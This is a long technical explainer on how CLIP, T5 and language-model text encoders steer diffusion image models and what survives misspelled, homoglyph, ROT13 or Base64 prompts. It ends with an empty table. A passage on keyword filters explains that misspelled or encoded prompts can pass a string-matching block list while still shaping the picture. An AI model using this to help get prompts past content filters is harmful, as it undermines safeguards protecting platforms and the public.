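# How CLIP and other text encoders steer diffusion models, and what they recover from nonsense, misspelled or encoded prompts

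## What a text-to-image model does with a prompt

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Most such models, including the well-known Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, use two neural networks. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and an image network produces a picture to fit those vectors. The image network never receives the typed characters. *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still calls a separate, pretrained text model the "predominant" design, although it also reports strong generators trained without one. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in encoders from CLIP, the pair of text and image encoders that OpenAI published in 2021, to larger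 language models such as T5 and Qwen.

A made-up word or a coded message can affect the picture only after it passes through the text encoder. This step is easiest to follow with a plain prompt such as "a red cube".

### From noise to picture

Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe diffusion as a pair of opposite processes: one gradually turns data into noise, and the model learns to run the other, from noise back to data. In the version of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, each training step takes a clean image, picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and mixes in that much random noise. The network sees only the noisy result and estimates the noise. A text-to-image model gives the network the prompt's vectors as well, so training reduces the error

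$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $x_t$ the noisy image at level $t$, $c$ the prompt's vectors and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate.

Generation starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise in the image, the program removes a little of it, and the process repeats. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook on Stable Diffusion 1.4, uses 30 such steps for its first picture. The steps run on a compressed version of the image, an approach from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), so the network handles 16,384 numbers instead of the finished picture's 786,432. After the last step, a decoder expands the result to full size.

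The prompt influences every denoising step. With the vectors for "a red cube" as input, subtracting each noise estimate makes the image look slightly more like a red cube. Cross-attention carries the vectors into the image network, and classifier-free guidance amplifies their effect. No step checks whether the vectors make sense. The network removes noise even when they come from a garbled prompt, so a finished-looking image doesn't show that the model extracted any meaning from the text.

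### Tokens

The text encoder works on numbers, so the program first cuts the prompt into tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. CLIP and many language models use a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding, a data compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted for machine translation. The procedure begins with single characters and a mark for the end of each word. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

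Their toy example has a dictionary of four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". With "·" as the end-of-word mark, it yields these merges:

- r + · → r·
- l + o → lo
- lo + w → low
- e + r· → er·

The word "lower" is not in the dictionary, but applying the merges to it in order produces "low" and "er·", which both appear in the four words. Frequent words end up as single tokens under this scheme, rarer ones are split into several pieces, and a string unlike anything in the training text is split almost into single characters.

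OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.utils.tokenizer* reproduces the code of CLIP's tokenizer, which starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. The vocabulary of 49,408 entries consists of a mid-word and a word-final form of each of the 256 possible bytes, 48,894 merges, and two markers for the start and end of the text. Because all computer text consists of bytes, this vocabulary can represent any string. The code also converts text to lower case and treats each digit separately.

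Small changes in a word can replace its tokens entirely. *CLIP Byte Pair Encoding JavaScript Port*, a version of the tokenizer for web programmers, turns "magnificent" into token 10724 and "magnificently" into tokens 9725 and 2922. The numbers don't show that the words are related, so the encoder has to learn that from examples. Less familiar strings break into more tokens. In a page of notes titled *CLIP*, "a painting of a cat" gets one token per word, while the name "bozuman" gets three.

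In an example from Spingarn and colleagues, "a red cube" becomes "a", "red", "cu" and "be". A tokenizer with different merges may keep "cube" whole. Ordinary words can be split too. Spingarn and colleagues estimate that T5's tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in a large set of everyday image captions.

### Embeddings and what the encoder adds

Each token number corresponds to one row of a table. That row is the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The program adds a second vector to it for the token's position. Split in the way just described, "a red cube" fills six of the 77 positions, counting the start and end markers, and padding fills the other 71.

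At this point the vector for "be" is the same whether the token ends the word "cube" or is the verb. CLIP adds context with a transformer, a type of neural network. For each position in the text, every layer of the transformer computes how relevant other positions are and adds a mix of their contents, weighted by relevance, to that position's vector. After several layers, the vector for "be" can reflect the "red" and "cu" before it.

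In CLIP's text encoder, the vector at each position can depend only on that position and earlier ones. The vector at "red" is therefore identical in "red cube" and "red wine", while the vectors at "cube" and "wine" can depend on "red". In Calvin University's notebook, which uses the prompt "A picture of a puppy", replacing the table row for "puppy" changed every output vector from that position on but none before it.

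The same notebook shows that the typed word matters little once its embedding has changed. When the embedding for "puppy" was replaced with the one for "cat", the model no longer drew a puppy, even though the text still read "puppy". An even average of the embeddings for "puppy" and "skunk" produced an animal that was half one and half the other, although no token in the vocabulary stands for that average. A string's vectors can therefore have a visible and specific effect even if the string means nothing in any language.

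The encoder outputs one vector per position, and each vector carries information about its context. CLIP also produces a pooled embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole prompt. It comes from the position of the end marker, which can include information from every earlier position.

### How CLIP learned

The information in these vectors depends on what the encoder's training rewarded. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mainly words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, along with common word pairs and article titles. They included up to 20,000 pairs per query. This selection favoured ordinary English words and names.

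CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word, but this scaled badly. A 63-million-parameter language model learned to recognise the object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. They then replaced word prediction with the easier task of identifying which text "as a whole" belongs to which image, which made learning another four times more efficient.

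The resulting method is contrastive, meaning that it compares right pairings with wrong ones. An image encoder turns each of $N$ images into a vector $u_i$ and a text encoder turns each of their $N$ captions into a vector $v_i$, all scaled to length one. The product $u_i \cdot v_j$ then measures how closely image $i$ and caption $j$ point in the same direction. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

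where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in similarity count. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with everything else, from a starting value of 0.07.

The left-hand fraction is the probability the model assigns to image $i$'s own caption among all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it assigns to caption $i$'s own image among all the images. The loss falls as both probabilities rise, so training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 wrong ones. A model that assigned equal probability to every option would have a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero.

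For "a red cube", the encoder does well if the caption's vector lies closer to the photograph of the red cube than to the other images in the batch. If no other image in the batch shows a cube, "cube" is enough to identify the match, and the encoder doesn't need to register the colour. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained separate networks to reconstruct captions from the single text vector of CLIP and similar models. Consistent with this account, reconstruction from CLIP's vector was poor for captions that involved relations between objects, counts, negations, or which attribute belongs to which object.

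Spelling, like word order or number, affects the loss only where it helps match pictures to captions. The task did not require the text encoder to correct a misspelled word, name its letters or decode an encoded sentence into English. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023) introduced a later variant that scores each image-caption pair as a match or a mismatch on its own, rather than relative to other pairs in the batch, but this gives the encoder no more reason to learn any of these things.

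This argument is about what training rewards, and a model could still learn something about letters as a by-product. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learned to read some of the text in images. Training would reward this when a caption repeats the words on a shop sign, for example. A misspelling that appears often enough in captions could also become another name for the thing pictured. This is less likely to happen with a cipher, because web captions seldom describe a picture in enciphered text.

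### Four kinds of unusual prompt

Prompts that replace an ordinary description with something else differ in what they preserve of the description. The table shows possible replacements for "a red cube".

| Kind of input | Example | Relation to the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word | a red snudgeoid | None: no original word exists |
| Misspelling | a red cueb | Most letters remain, some out of place |
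| Homoglyph | a rеd cube, with a Cyrillic "е" in "red" | Looks the same, but one character has a different code |
| Encoded text | n erq phor (ROT13) or YSByZWQgY3ViZQ== (Base64) | A fixed rule leads back to the original |

A nonsense word is a string that is not a word in any language. Because it has no correct picture, one can only ask whether the model responds to it consistently and what in the string accounts for the response. Misspellings and homoglyphs are both obfuscated text: the words no longer match their normal spelling, but a reader can still recover them. A person sees the transposed letters in "cueb" but overlooks a Cyrillic "е" in place of the Latin "e". For CLIP's tokenizer, the Cyrillic letter is the larger change, since it consists of two bytes that do not occur in the English word.

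To read encoded text, a reader must reverse the rule that produced it. ROT13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Base64 rewrites the bytes of a text using 64 printable characters. Both preserve the whole message, but a reader who looks only for familiar words won't find it.

Even misspellings and rare words can make a model fail. DrawBench, a common set of test prompts, has categories for them, but Spingarn and colleagues left these out of their experiments because Stable Diffusion 3 and two FLUX models already often failed on them.

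Much of the interest in these inputs comes from keyword filters, which compare the characters of a prompt with a list of strings and block the prompt if they find a match. A filter whose list contained only "cube" would block "a red cube" but allow "a red cueb" and both encoded versions. The text encoder instead computes vectors from tokens, so two strings that the filter treats as unrelated may produce vectors with similar effects on the picture. They may also produce vectors with very different effects, so a prompt can pass the filter without conveying its intended meaning to the image network.

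### Decoding or surviving fragments

If someone types an altered form of "a red cube" and the model produces a red cube, it may have decoded the prompt by reversing the alteration and recovering the words. Or the text encoder may have responded to fragments that survived. In "a red cueb", for example, "red" is intact, and "cueb" may yield tokens that the encoder associates with cubes.

The two explanations predict different results. A system that can reverse ROT13 should do about as well with the ROT13 form of "a blue teapot" as with that of any other short description, because the same rule applies to all of them. If the system is responding to fragments, its success would vary with which pieces the tokenizer happened to find, and should fade as the alteration leaves fewer of them. One fitting picture is compatible with either explanation, and also with luck if the hidden subject is something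 the model often draws anyway. Decoding cannot explain the response to a nonsense word, because there is no message to recover.

Some commercial services use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model. If that language model decodes a Base64 prompt, the text encoder receives an ordinary English sentence. A correct picture then shows that the service as a whole decoded the prompt, but it isn't evidence that the text encoder can read Base64.

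## How text embeddings enter the image network

The text encoder's vectors enter the image network by two main routes. Per-token conditioning supplies one vector for every position in the prompt, so different parts of the picture can draw on different words. Pooled conditioning supplies a single vector for the whole prompt, which acts on every part of the picture in the same way. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses only per-token conditioning, which makes it the simplest design to follow.

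### Cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses the text encoder from ViT-L/14, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models. The encoder runs once per prompt and produces a table of 77 rows, one per token position, with 768 numbers in each. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists no pooled embedding for this model, so the image network receives only these 59,136 numbers about the prompt.

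The image network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes a picture at several resolutions, from fine to coarse and back to fine. It works on the compressed image, here a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Its convolution layers mix each cell's features with those of its neighbours, and the cross-attention layers between them mix in the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* defines the operation as

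$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

with $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(x_t)$, $K = W_K\,c$ and $V = W_V\,c$. Here $\varphi(x_t)$ stands for the U-Net's current features of the noisy image and $c$ for the 77 text vectors. The three $W$ are matrices that each layer learns in training. The queries $Q$ therefore come from the picture, while the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text.

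At the finest level of the U-Net, a cross-attention layer works like this:

1. It computes a query for each of the 4,096 cells, and a key and a value for each of the 77 token positions.
2. It takes the product of every query with every key, which gives a grid of 4,096 by 77 scores. It divides these by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, because longer vectors would otherwise tend to produce larger scores.
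3. For each cell, the softmax function turns the 77 scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results and adds the sum to the cell's features.

In an example with only three tokens, a patch of the image where a cube is forming might have scores, after the division, of 2.0 for "cube", 0.5 for "red" and 0.1 for "a". Softmax raises $e$ to each score, which gives 7.389, 1.649 and 1.105, then divides each result by their sum, 10.143, to get weights of about 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The patch receives 0.73 times the value for "cube", plus 0.16 times the value for "red", plus 0.11 times the value for "a". A background patch has a different query, so it gets different weights.

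CLIP's vector at "cube" can already reflect the "red" before it, so the patch may get its colour from that vector. A weight of 0.73 on "cube" therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the information is about cubes. The padding after the prompt can also matter, because it comes after every word and its vectors can carry information about the whole prompt. When the prompt is short, padding fills most of the rows.

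The attention weights add up to one even when no token suits the patch, so a nonsense word or a line of Base64 still feeds some mix of values into every patch. The U-Net may have learned to work around this by putting weight on the start marker, which adds nothing specific to the text. The marker comes before the prompt, so its vector is the same for every prompt. The formula shows that this workaround is possible, but not how often it happens.

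The same 77 vectors enter every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. The queries change as the image forms, so a patch could attend mainly to "cube" in the early steps and to "red" later.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, training the image network does not change the text vectors. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* describes a text encoder trained together with the U-Net, but the developers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 used OpenAI's CLIP unchanged and trained only the U-Net. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) also left the text encoders unchanged for Stable Diffusion 3. Since a caption's vectors never changed, they computed them all once, before training. If CLIP gives "cueb" vectors unlike those for "cube", the image network can't correct the encoder, but it can learn which pictures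 go with those vectors if the misspelling occurs often enough in its training captions.

### Classifier-free guidance

Generated pictures improve a good deal when the program exaggerates the prompt's effect. An earlier method used a second network, a classifier that recognised classes of object in noisy images, to push each denoising step towards the desired class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. During training they replaced the condition with a blank at random, so that one network learned to estimate the noise both with and without it. At each generation step, the program computes both estimates and extends the difference between them. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the rule in its usual form, with an empty caption as the blank:

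$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty caption and $s$ is the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a strength $w$, which equals $s - 1$.

Suppose the estimate for one of the numbers in the compressed image is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At a scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the program uses 0.20 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.95, far above both estimates. A scale of 1 would give 0.30, the estimate with the prompt, and a scale of 0 would give 0.20, ignoring the prompt.

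If the two noise estimates were exact, subtracting their difference from the image would move it in the direction in which the ratio $p(x_t \mid c)/p(x_t)$ grows fastest, towards images that are more probable with this prompt than without it. Guidance would then act roughly as if it raised this ratio to the power $s$. Suppose the vectors for "snudgeoid" make rounded shapes 10% more probable. At a scale of 7.5, the factor of 1.1 becomes $1.1^{7.5}$, or about 2.04, so guidance roughly doubles the weight of rounded shapes, even if the tendency would be hard to notice in unguided pictures. This is only a rough guide because, as Ho and Salimans note, the difference between a trained network's two estimates is in general not the gradient of any classifier.

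The guidance rule works the same way whether or not the prompt means anything. If a nonsense prompt moves the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.22, guidance raises it to 0.35, a larger shift than the real prompt produced without guidance. Any difference between the prompt's vectors and those of the empty caption can contribute, including differences due to the number of tokens or a fragment that resembles a word. If the vectors made no difference, the rule would return 0.20, and the process would still produce the kind of picture that the network generates without a prompt. When a nonsense word keeps producing the same sort of picture, its vectors must be having some consistent effect, but the underlying association may be weak.

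Stronger guidance improves the match to the prompt but reduces diversity, according to *Generative Models* (2026). Ho and Salimans illustrate this with three clusters of points, one for each class. As guidance gets stronger, the probability of each class moves away from the other two and gathers in a smaller region. Four pictures of a "snudgeoid" will therefore tend to look more alike at a high guidance scale than at a low one, even though the word and its vectors are the same. An experiment that measures their consistency has to hold the scale constant.

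Settings differ widely between models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, the documentation for a small open model, gives an example with a guidance scale of 4.0 and 50 steps. *FLUX.2 klein 4B*, the documentation for the faster version, uses a scale of 1.0 and four steps. At 1.0, the guidance rule amplifies nothing during generation. However, the faster version is distilled, meaning it learned to reproduce a slower model's results in fewer steps, so some of the effect of guidance may be built into its weights.

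### DALL-E 2: from text embedding to image embedding

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 puts an extra stage between the text and the picture. In the design that Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, describe, a network called the prior first turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, the kind of vector that CLIP's image encoder gives to a photograph. A second network, the decoder, generates a picture from that embedding. *Image Generation Models* (2026) writes the two stages as

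$$p(x \mid y) = p(x \mid z, y)\; p(z \mid y)$$

where $y$ is the caption, $z$ the image embedding and $x$ the picture.

The more successful version of the prior is itself a diffusion model. It starts from a random vector and removes noise step by step, guided by the encoded caption and CLIP's pooled text embedding. The program generates two candidates this way and keeps the one with the larger dot product with the text embedding.

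A text embedding can also go straight into the decoder, because CLIP's training places captions and pictures in a shared space. Ramesh and colleagues tried this and got reasonable pictures, but of lower quality than those from the full system with the prior. They measured quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures, for which lower is better. Text embeddings in a decoder built for image embeddings scored 16.55, a decoder trained on text embeddings scored 9.16, and the full system scored 7.99. People preferred the full system to the decoder trained on text embeddings 57.0% of the time for realism and 53.1% for match to the caption, both plus or minus 3.1 points.

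DALL-E 2's decoder uses the image embedding in two ways. It adds one version to the vector that encodes the current noise level, and turns another into four extra tokens, which join the token vectors from a separate text encoder. The decoder therefore combines pooled and per-token conditioning.

In this design, even a nonsense word such as "snudgeoid" probably leads the prior to output something close to the embedding of an actual picture, because the prior learned to produce those embeddings. That output settles much of the picture's content before the decoder starts, so guidance in the decoder can change the content less. Ramesh and colleagues saw this with the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table". As they raised the decoder's guidance scale, lighting and shadows became more realistic but the content stayed the same. In GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model without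 a prior, camera angle, colour and size converged as guidance increased.

A single image embedding also loses information. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at giving each cube its own colour. It was also poor at writing legible signs. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the CLIP embedding does not store spelling precisely. They add that byte-pair encoding hides the spelling of a caption's words from the model, so it can learn to draw a token's letters only if its training images show that token written out.

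### SDXL: two CLIP encoders and a pooled embedding

SDXL, from 2023, keeps the cross-attention of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but supplies it with larger text embeddings. Both CLIP ViT-L and the larger ViT-bigG from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, encode each prompt. At each of the 77 token positions, the program joins the 768 numbers from CLIP to the 1,280 from OpenCLIP, for a total of 2,048. Joining them by position makes sense because both encoders use the same token vocabulary. If a misspelling breaks a word into odd fragments, both encoders therefore receive the same fragments.

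Podell and colleagues also added OpenCLIP's pooled embedding. It enters together with the vector that encodes the noise level, so every cell of the image receives it in the same form. It can shift the whole picture, but on its own it can't make one corner red and another blue.

SDXL also changes where the text enters the U-Net. Podell and colleagues left out attention at the finest level and placed two transformer blocks at the middle level and ten at the coarsest. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the coarsest grid has 32 by 32 cells, each covering an area of 32 by 32 pixels.

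Researchers still build on SDXL. For example, *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) starts from it, with the same 2,048-number text vectors, to make a generator that needs only one step.

### Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1: adding T5

Unlike CLIP, Google's language model T5 was trained only on text. *Image Generation Models* recounts that Google's Imagen used T5-XXL, the largest version of T5, in 2022. Stable Diffusion 3 combines T5-XXL with SDXL's two text encoders.

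Esser and colleagues join the pooled embeddings of the two CLIP-type encoders into one vector of 2,048 numbers. They also join the two encoders' per-token vectors, as in SDXL, and pad each row with zeros to 4,096 numbers, the width of T5's vectors. Then they add T5's 77 rows below the 77 CLIP rows, which makes a table of 154 by 4,096. T5 has its own tokenizer, so its fifth row may stand for a different piece of the prompt than CLIP's fifth row, but the rows don't need to correspond because the two tables are stacked.

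The image network is a diffusion transformer. It cuts the compressed image into small patches, 4,096 of them for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Text and image positions form one sequence of 4,250, and attention runs across all of it, although text and image keep separate sets of weights. This differs from cross-attention in two ways that matter for strange prompts:

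- **The text vectors change inside the image network.** Information flows from image to text as well as from text to image, so the vectors for a garbled word can shift from layer to layer as the picture develops.
- **Text competes with the picture for weight.** In cross-attention, the 77 text positions share all of a patch's weight. In Stable Diffusion 3, a patch can give nearly all its weight to other patches, so the network has more freedom to ignore text that is of no use.

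When Esser and colleagues trained several kinds of image network on the same data, this joint attention clearly outperformed a transformer with ordinary cross-attention.

The pooled vector takes a separate path. The network combines it with the noise level to compute the factors that scale and shift the features at every position. Esser and colleagues also kept the per-token vectors because they thought the pooled vector retains only coarse information about the text.

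Stable Diffusion 3 uses rectified flow, a variant of diffusion that trains on straight paths between image and noise. Classifier-free guidance works the same way with it. To make guidance possible, Esser and colleagues set the output of each of the three text encoders to zero in 46.4% of training steps, independently of the other two, so all three were zero in about 10% of steps (0.464³ ≈ 0.10). This also trained the network on every combination of encoders, so a user can leave one out.

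*DiTailed* (2026) lists both FLUX.1, Black Forest Labs' 2024 model family, and Stable Diffusion 3 as combining CLIP and T5, but the two use the encoders differently. In FLUX.1's released code, T5 supplies all the per-token vectors, and CLIP ViT-L supplies only its pooled embedding, a 768-number summary of the whole prompt. If CLIP associates the fragments of a made-up word with an animal, that association can influence FLUX.1 only through the pooled embedding. Results from Stable Diffusion 1.5, where CLIP's vector for each fragment reaches the image network directly, may therefore not apply to FLUX.1.

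T5's vectors also depend on context differently from CLIP's: each position can reflect the words after it as well as those before it.

### FLUX.2 and the models of late 2026

FLUX.2, announced in November 2025, uses neither CLIP nor T5. Black Forest Labs (2025) coupled a rectified flow transformer with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, a language model that can also process images. The language model provides per-token vectors but no pooled embedding. According to Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the software library by default accepts prompts of up to 512 tokens and takes the vectors from selected layers of the language model. Smaller versions of FLUX.2 use other encoders, such as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model listed in Vercel's *FLUX.2 [klein] 9B*.

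As a text encoder, the Mistral model processes the prompt without generating text, and the program takes the vectors that form inside it. The same model can also rewrite the prompt beforehand, which is called prompt upsampling. Black Forest Labs recommends this option for the largest open version of FLUX.2. The model may therefore decode a Base64 prompt during upsampling, before encoding it. Without upsampling, any decoding would have to take place in the vectors themselves or in the image network. In the library that Hugging Face documents, upsampling runs only if the user sets a value for it, so a researcher can test prompts with and without it.

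Black Forest Labs (2026) introduced FLUX 3, the successor to FLUX.2, in July 2026 as a single architecture that learns from images, video and audio together. An open version with 5.6 billion parameters followed in October. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) states that its parameter counts cover the image generator but not text encoders, and it lists prompt upsampling as part of the company's online service. The latest release, described in Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), dates from 3 December. FLUX 3 may not use the same encoder as FLUX.2. Like FLUX.2, Alibaba's Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a language model that also processes images, as *DiTailed* notes.

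The table sets the six designs side by side.

| Model | Source of the text information | Per-token vectors | Pooled vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | CLIP and a separate text encoder | The text encoder's output, plus four tokens from the image embedding | CLIP image embedding from the prior |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | CLIP ViT-L | 77 × 768 | None |
| SDXL (2023) | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | 77 × 2,048 | From OpenCLIP |
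| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, T5-XXL | 154 × 4,096 | 2,048 numbers from the two CLIP-type encoders |
| FLUX.1 (2024) | CLIP ViT-L, T5-XXL | From T5 only | 768 numbers from CLIP |
| FLUX.2 (2025) | Mistral or Qwen3 language model | Up to 512 positions by default | None |

### Available information and used information

The design of a text encoder can rule out some explanations without an experiment. CLIP's tokenizer converts text to lower case, so "A RED CUBE" and "a red cube" give Stable Diffusion 1.5 the same vectors and, from the same starting noise, the same picture. Training the image network could not make it respond to the capitals. Stable Diffusion 3 could respond to them because its T5 tokenizer distinguishes upper and lower case. CLIP also has only 77 token positions and cannot encode the part of a prompt that exceeds them. A cipher that splits into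 many small tokens reaches this limit sooner than plain English does.

Giving the image network information about the text doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. Ramesh and colleagues kept the separate text encoder in DALL-E 2 because they hoped it would supply what CLIP's embedding lacked, such as which colour belongs to which object, but they found that it helped little.

T5 accounts for half of the text positions in Stable Diffusion 3, yet when Esser and colleagues replaced its vectors with zeros, people judging how well the pictures followed the prompt still preferred them to pictures made with T5 in 46% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. For written text in the picture, the figure fell to 38%.

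The same caution applies to the language models in newer systems. A language model that has learned to decode Base64 might produce vectors for "YSByZWQgY3ViZQ==" ("a red cube") that contain some information about a red cube. But the image network learned from the vectors of ordinary captions, so it may not respond to that information if it appears in a different form.

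## What survives misspelling, ciphers and Base64

An altered prompt can steer the picture only through the tokens it produces. CLIP's tokenizer is published and deterministic, so anyone can find those tokens without generating a picture. How the encoder responds to them can only be inferred from its design and training until someone tests it.

### Surviving letters and lost tokens

In the notes titled *CLIP*, "cat" is a single token, number 2368. Changing one letter to a digit, as in "c4t", removes that token. Zilliz's *Source code for towhee.models.clip.simple_tokenizer* (2022), a modified copy of OpenAI's tokenizer, first splits text into runs of letters, single digits and runs of other symbols, then merges characters only within these pieces, so "c4t" becomes "c", "4" and "t". Each piece gets its own end-of-word mark, so the tokens are identical to those for "c 4 t". The *CLIP Byte Pair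 Encoding JavaScript Port* likewise returns "abc123" as "abc 1 2 3".

The misspelling "c4t" keeps two of the three letters in "cat", but the encoder has to build any link to cats from three short tokens that have other uses. "C4", for example, can mean an explosive or a Citroën car. Each position in CLIP's text encoder depends only on itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "4" is the same in "a c4t" as in "a C4". Only the vectors from "t" onwards can reflect the whole string.

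The tokenizer first treats a misspelling made only of letters as a single piece, then splits it according to its merge rules. Even a misspelling that leaves "cat" intact, such as "cattt", loses the original token. The vocabulary has separate entries for a string at the end of a word and the same string followed by more letters, so a "cat" with letters after it has a different token number and embedding from the word "cat".

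### ROT13: a consistent spelling with other meanings

ROT13 turns "cat" into "png". Applying it again restores "cat", because two shifts of 13 go once around the 26-letter alphabet. Spaces, digits, punctuation and word lengths stay the same, and "cat" becomes "png" wherever it appears in a sentence. CLIP's tokenizer preserves the encoded message except for capital letters, which it also converts to lowercase in plain English.

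However, "png" is already the name of an image file format, and it appears in web captions for pictures of all kinds, often cut-outs on a transparent background. An encoder that responds to familiar strings might therefore give "png" vectors unrelated to cats.

ROT13 also turns "green" into "terra" and "clerk" into "pyrex". Such words make useful test prompts because decoding them should produce a different picture from matching fragments of the visible text. Given "n pyrex", the ROT13 form of "a clerk", a system that decodes should draw an office or shop worker, while one that responds to the visible text should draw glassware. Most words don't turn into other recognizable words. "Dog" becomes "qbt", which the tokenizer is likely to break into small pieces because it looks little like English.

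### Base64: no fixed spelling

Base64 works on bits, the zeros and ones in which computers store text. As Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, sets out, it takes three bytes at a time, cuts their 24 bits into four groups of six, and looks up each group in a table of 64 characters. For "cat", the steps are:

1. The letters c, a and t have the bytes 01100011, 01100001 and 01110100.
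2. Cut into sixes, these bits become 011000, 110110, 000101 and 110100.
3. As numbers, the groups are 24, 54, 5 and 52, which stand for Y, 2, F and 0.

Base64 turns "cat" into "Y2F0". The second character combines the last two bits of "c" with the first four bits of "a", and the third combines the rest of "a" with the first two bits of "t". No character encodes a whole letter, so no letter survives the way "c" and "t" do in "c4t".

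The spelling also changes with the word's position, because the groups of three bytes start from the beginning of the message:

- "cat" gives Y2F0
- " cat", with a space in front, gives IGNhdA==
- "a cat" gives YSBjYXQ=

The equals signs pad an incomplete last group. Capitalization also changes the code. CLIP treats "Cat" and "cat" as the same word in plain text, but "Cat" becomes Q2F0 in Base64.

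A word has only three basic spellings in Base64, because it can start at the first, second or third byte of a three-byte group. For "cat", the characters that don't depend on neighbouring letters are "Y2F0", "Nhd" and "jYX". An encoder could learn all three, but the tokenizer makes this harder because it splits the string without regard to the boundaries between groups. For example, "Black cat" becomes "YmxhY2sgY2F0", which ends in the complete code for "cat". CLIP's tokenizer divides this string into "ymxhy", "2", "sgy", "2", "f" and "0". This joins the "y" that begins the code for "cat" to "sg", which encodes part of "black" and the space after it.

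### Lost capitals and what a search could recover

Base64 treats capital and small letters as different symbols, so "Y" stands for 24 and "y" for 50. CLIP's tokenizer removes this distinction, because the code that Zilliz reproduces lower-cases the whole text before splitting it into tokens. The word "cat", which is "Y2F0" in Base64, therefore reaches the encoder as "y2f0". The original could have been Y2F0, Y2f0, y2F0 or y2f0, but all except the first decode to at least one byte outside the range used for English text, so someone who tried all four would still recover "cat".

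Longer messages are slightly more ambiguous. "YSBjYXQ=" has seven letters and so 128 possible capitalisations, two of which decode to plain text ("a cat" and "a Iat"). The code for "a red cube", "YSByZWQgY3ViZQ==", has 8,192 possible capitalisations, four of which decode to plain text: "a red cube", "a Xed cube", "a red cuHe" and "a Xed cuHe". Anyone who knows English can pick the right one. Each group of four characters decodes independently, so a program needs to try only 44 combinations to find all four readings.

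Lower-casing destroys part of the code, but the message can still be recovered. A fixed table from characters to letters is no longer enough, so a decoder has to search by generating the alternatives, decoding them and comparing the results.

Base16 and Base32 separate the problem of letter case from that of shifting spelling. Base16, also known as hex, is case-insensitive, according to Josefsson. It writes each byte as two symbols, so "cat" becomes "636174" wherever it occurs. Base32 is also case-insensitive, but it groups bytes in fives, so a word's spelling depends on its position. The table compares the five forms.

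| Form | "cat" becomes | First division by CLIP's tokenizer | Same spelling in every position? | Does lower-casing remove part of the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
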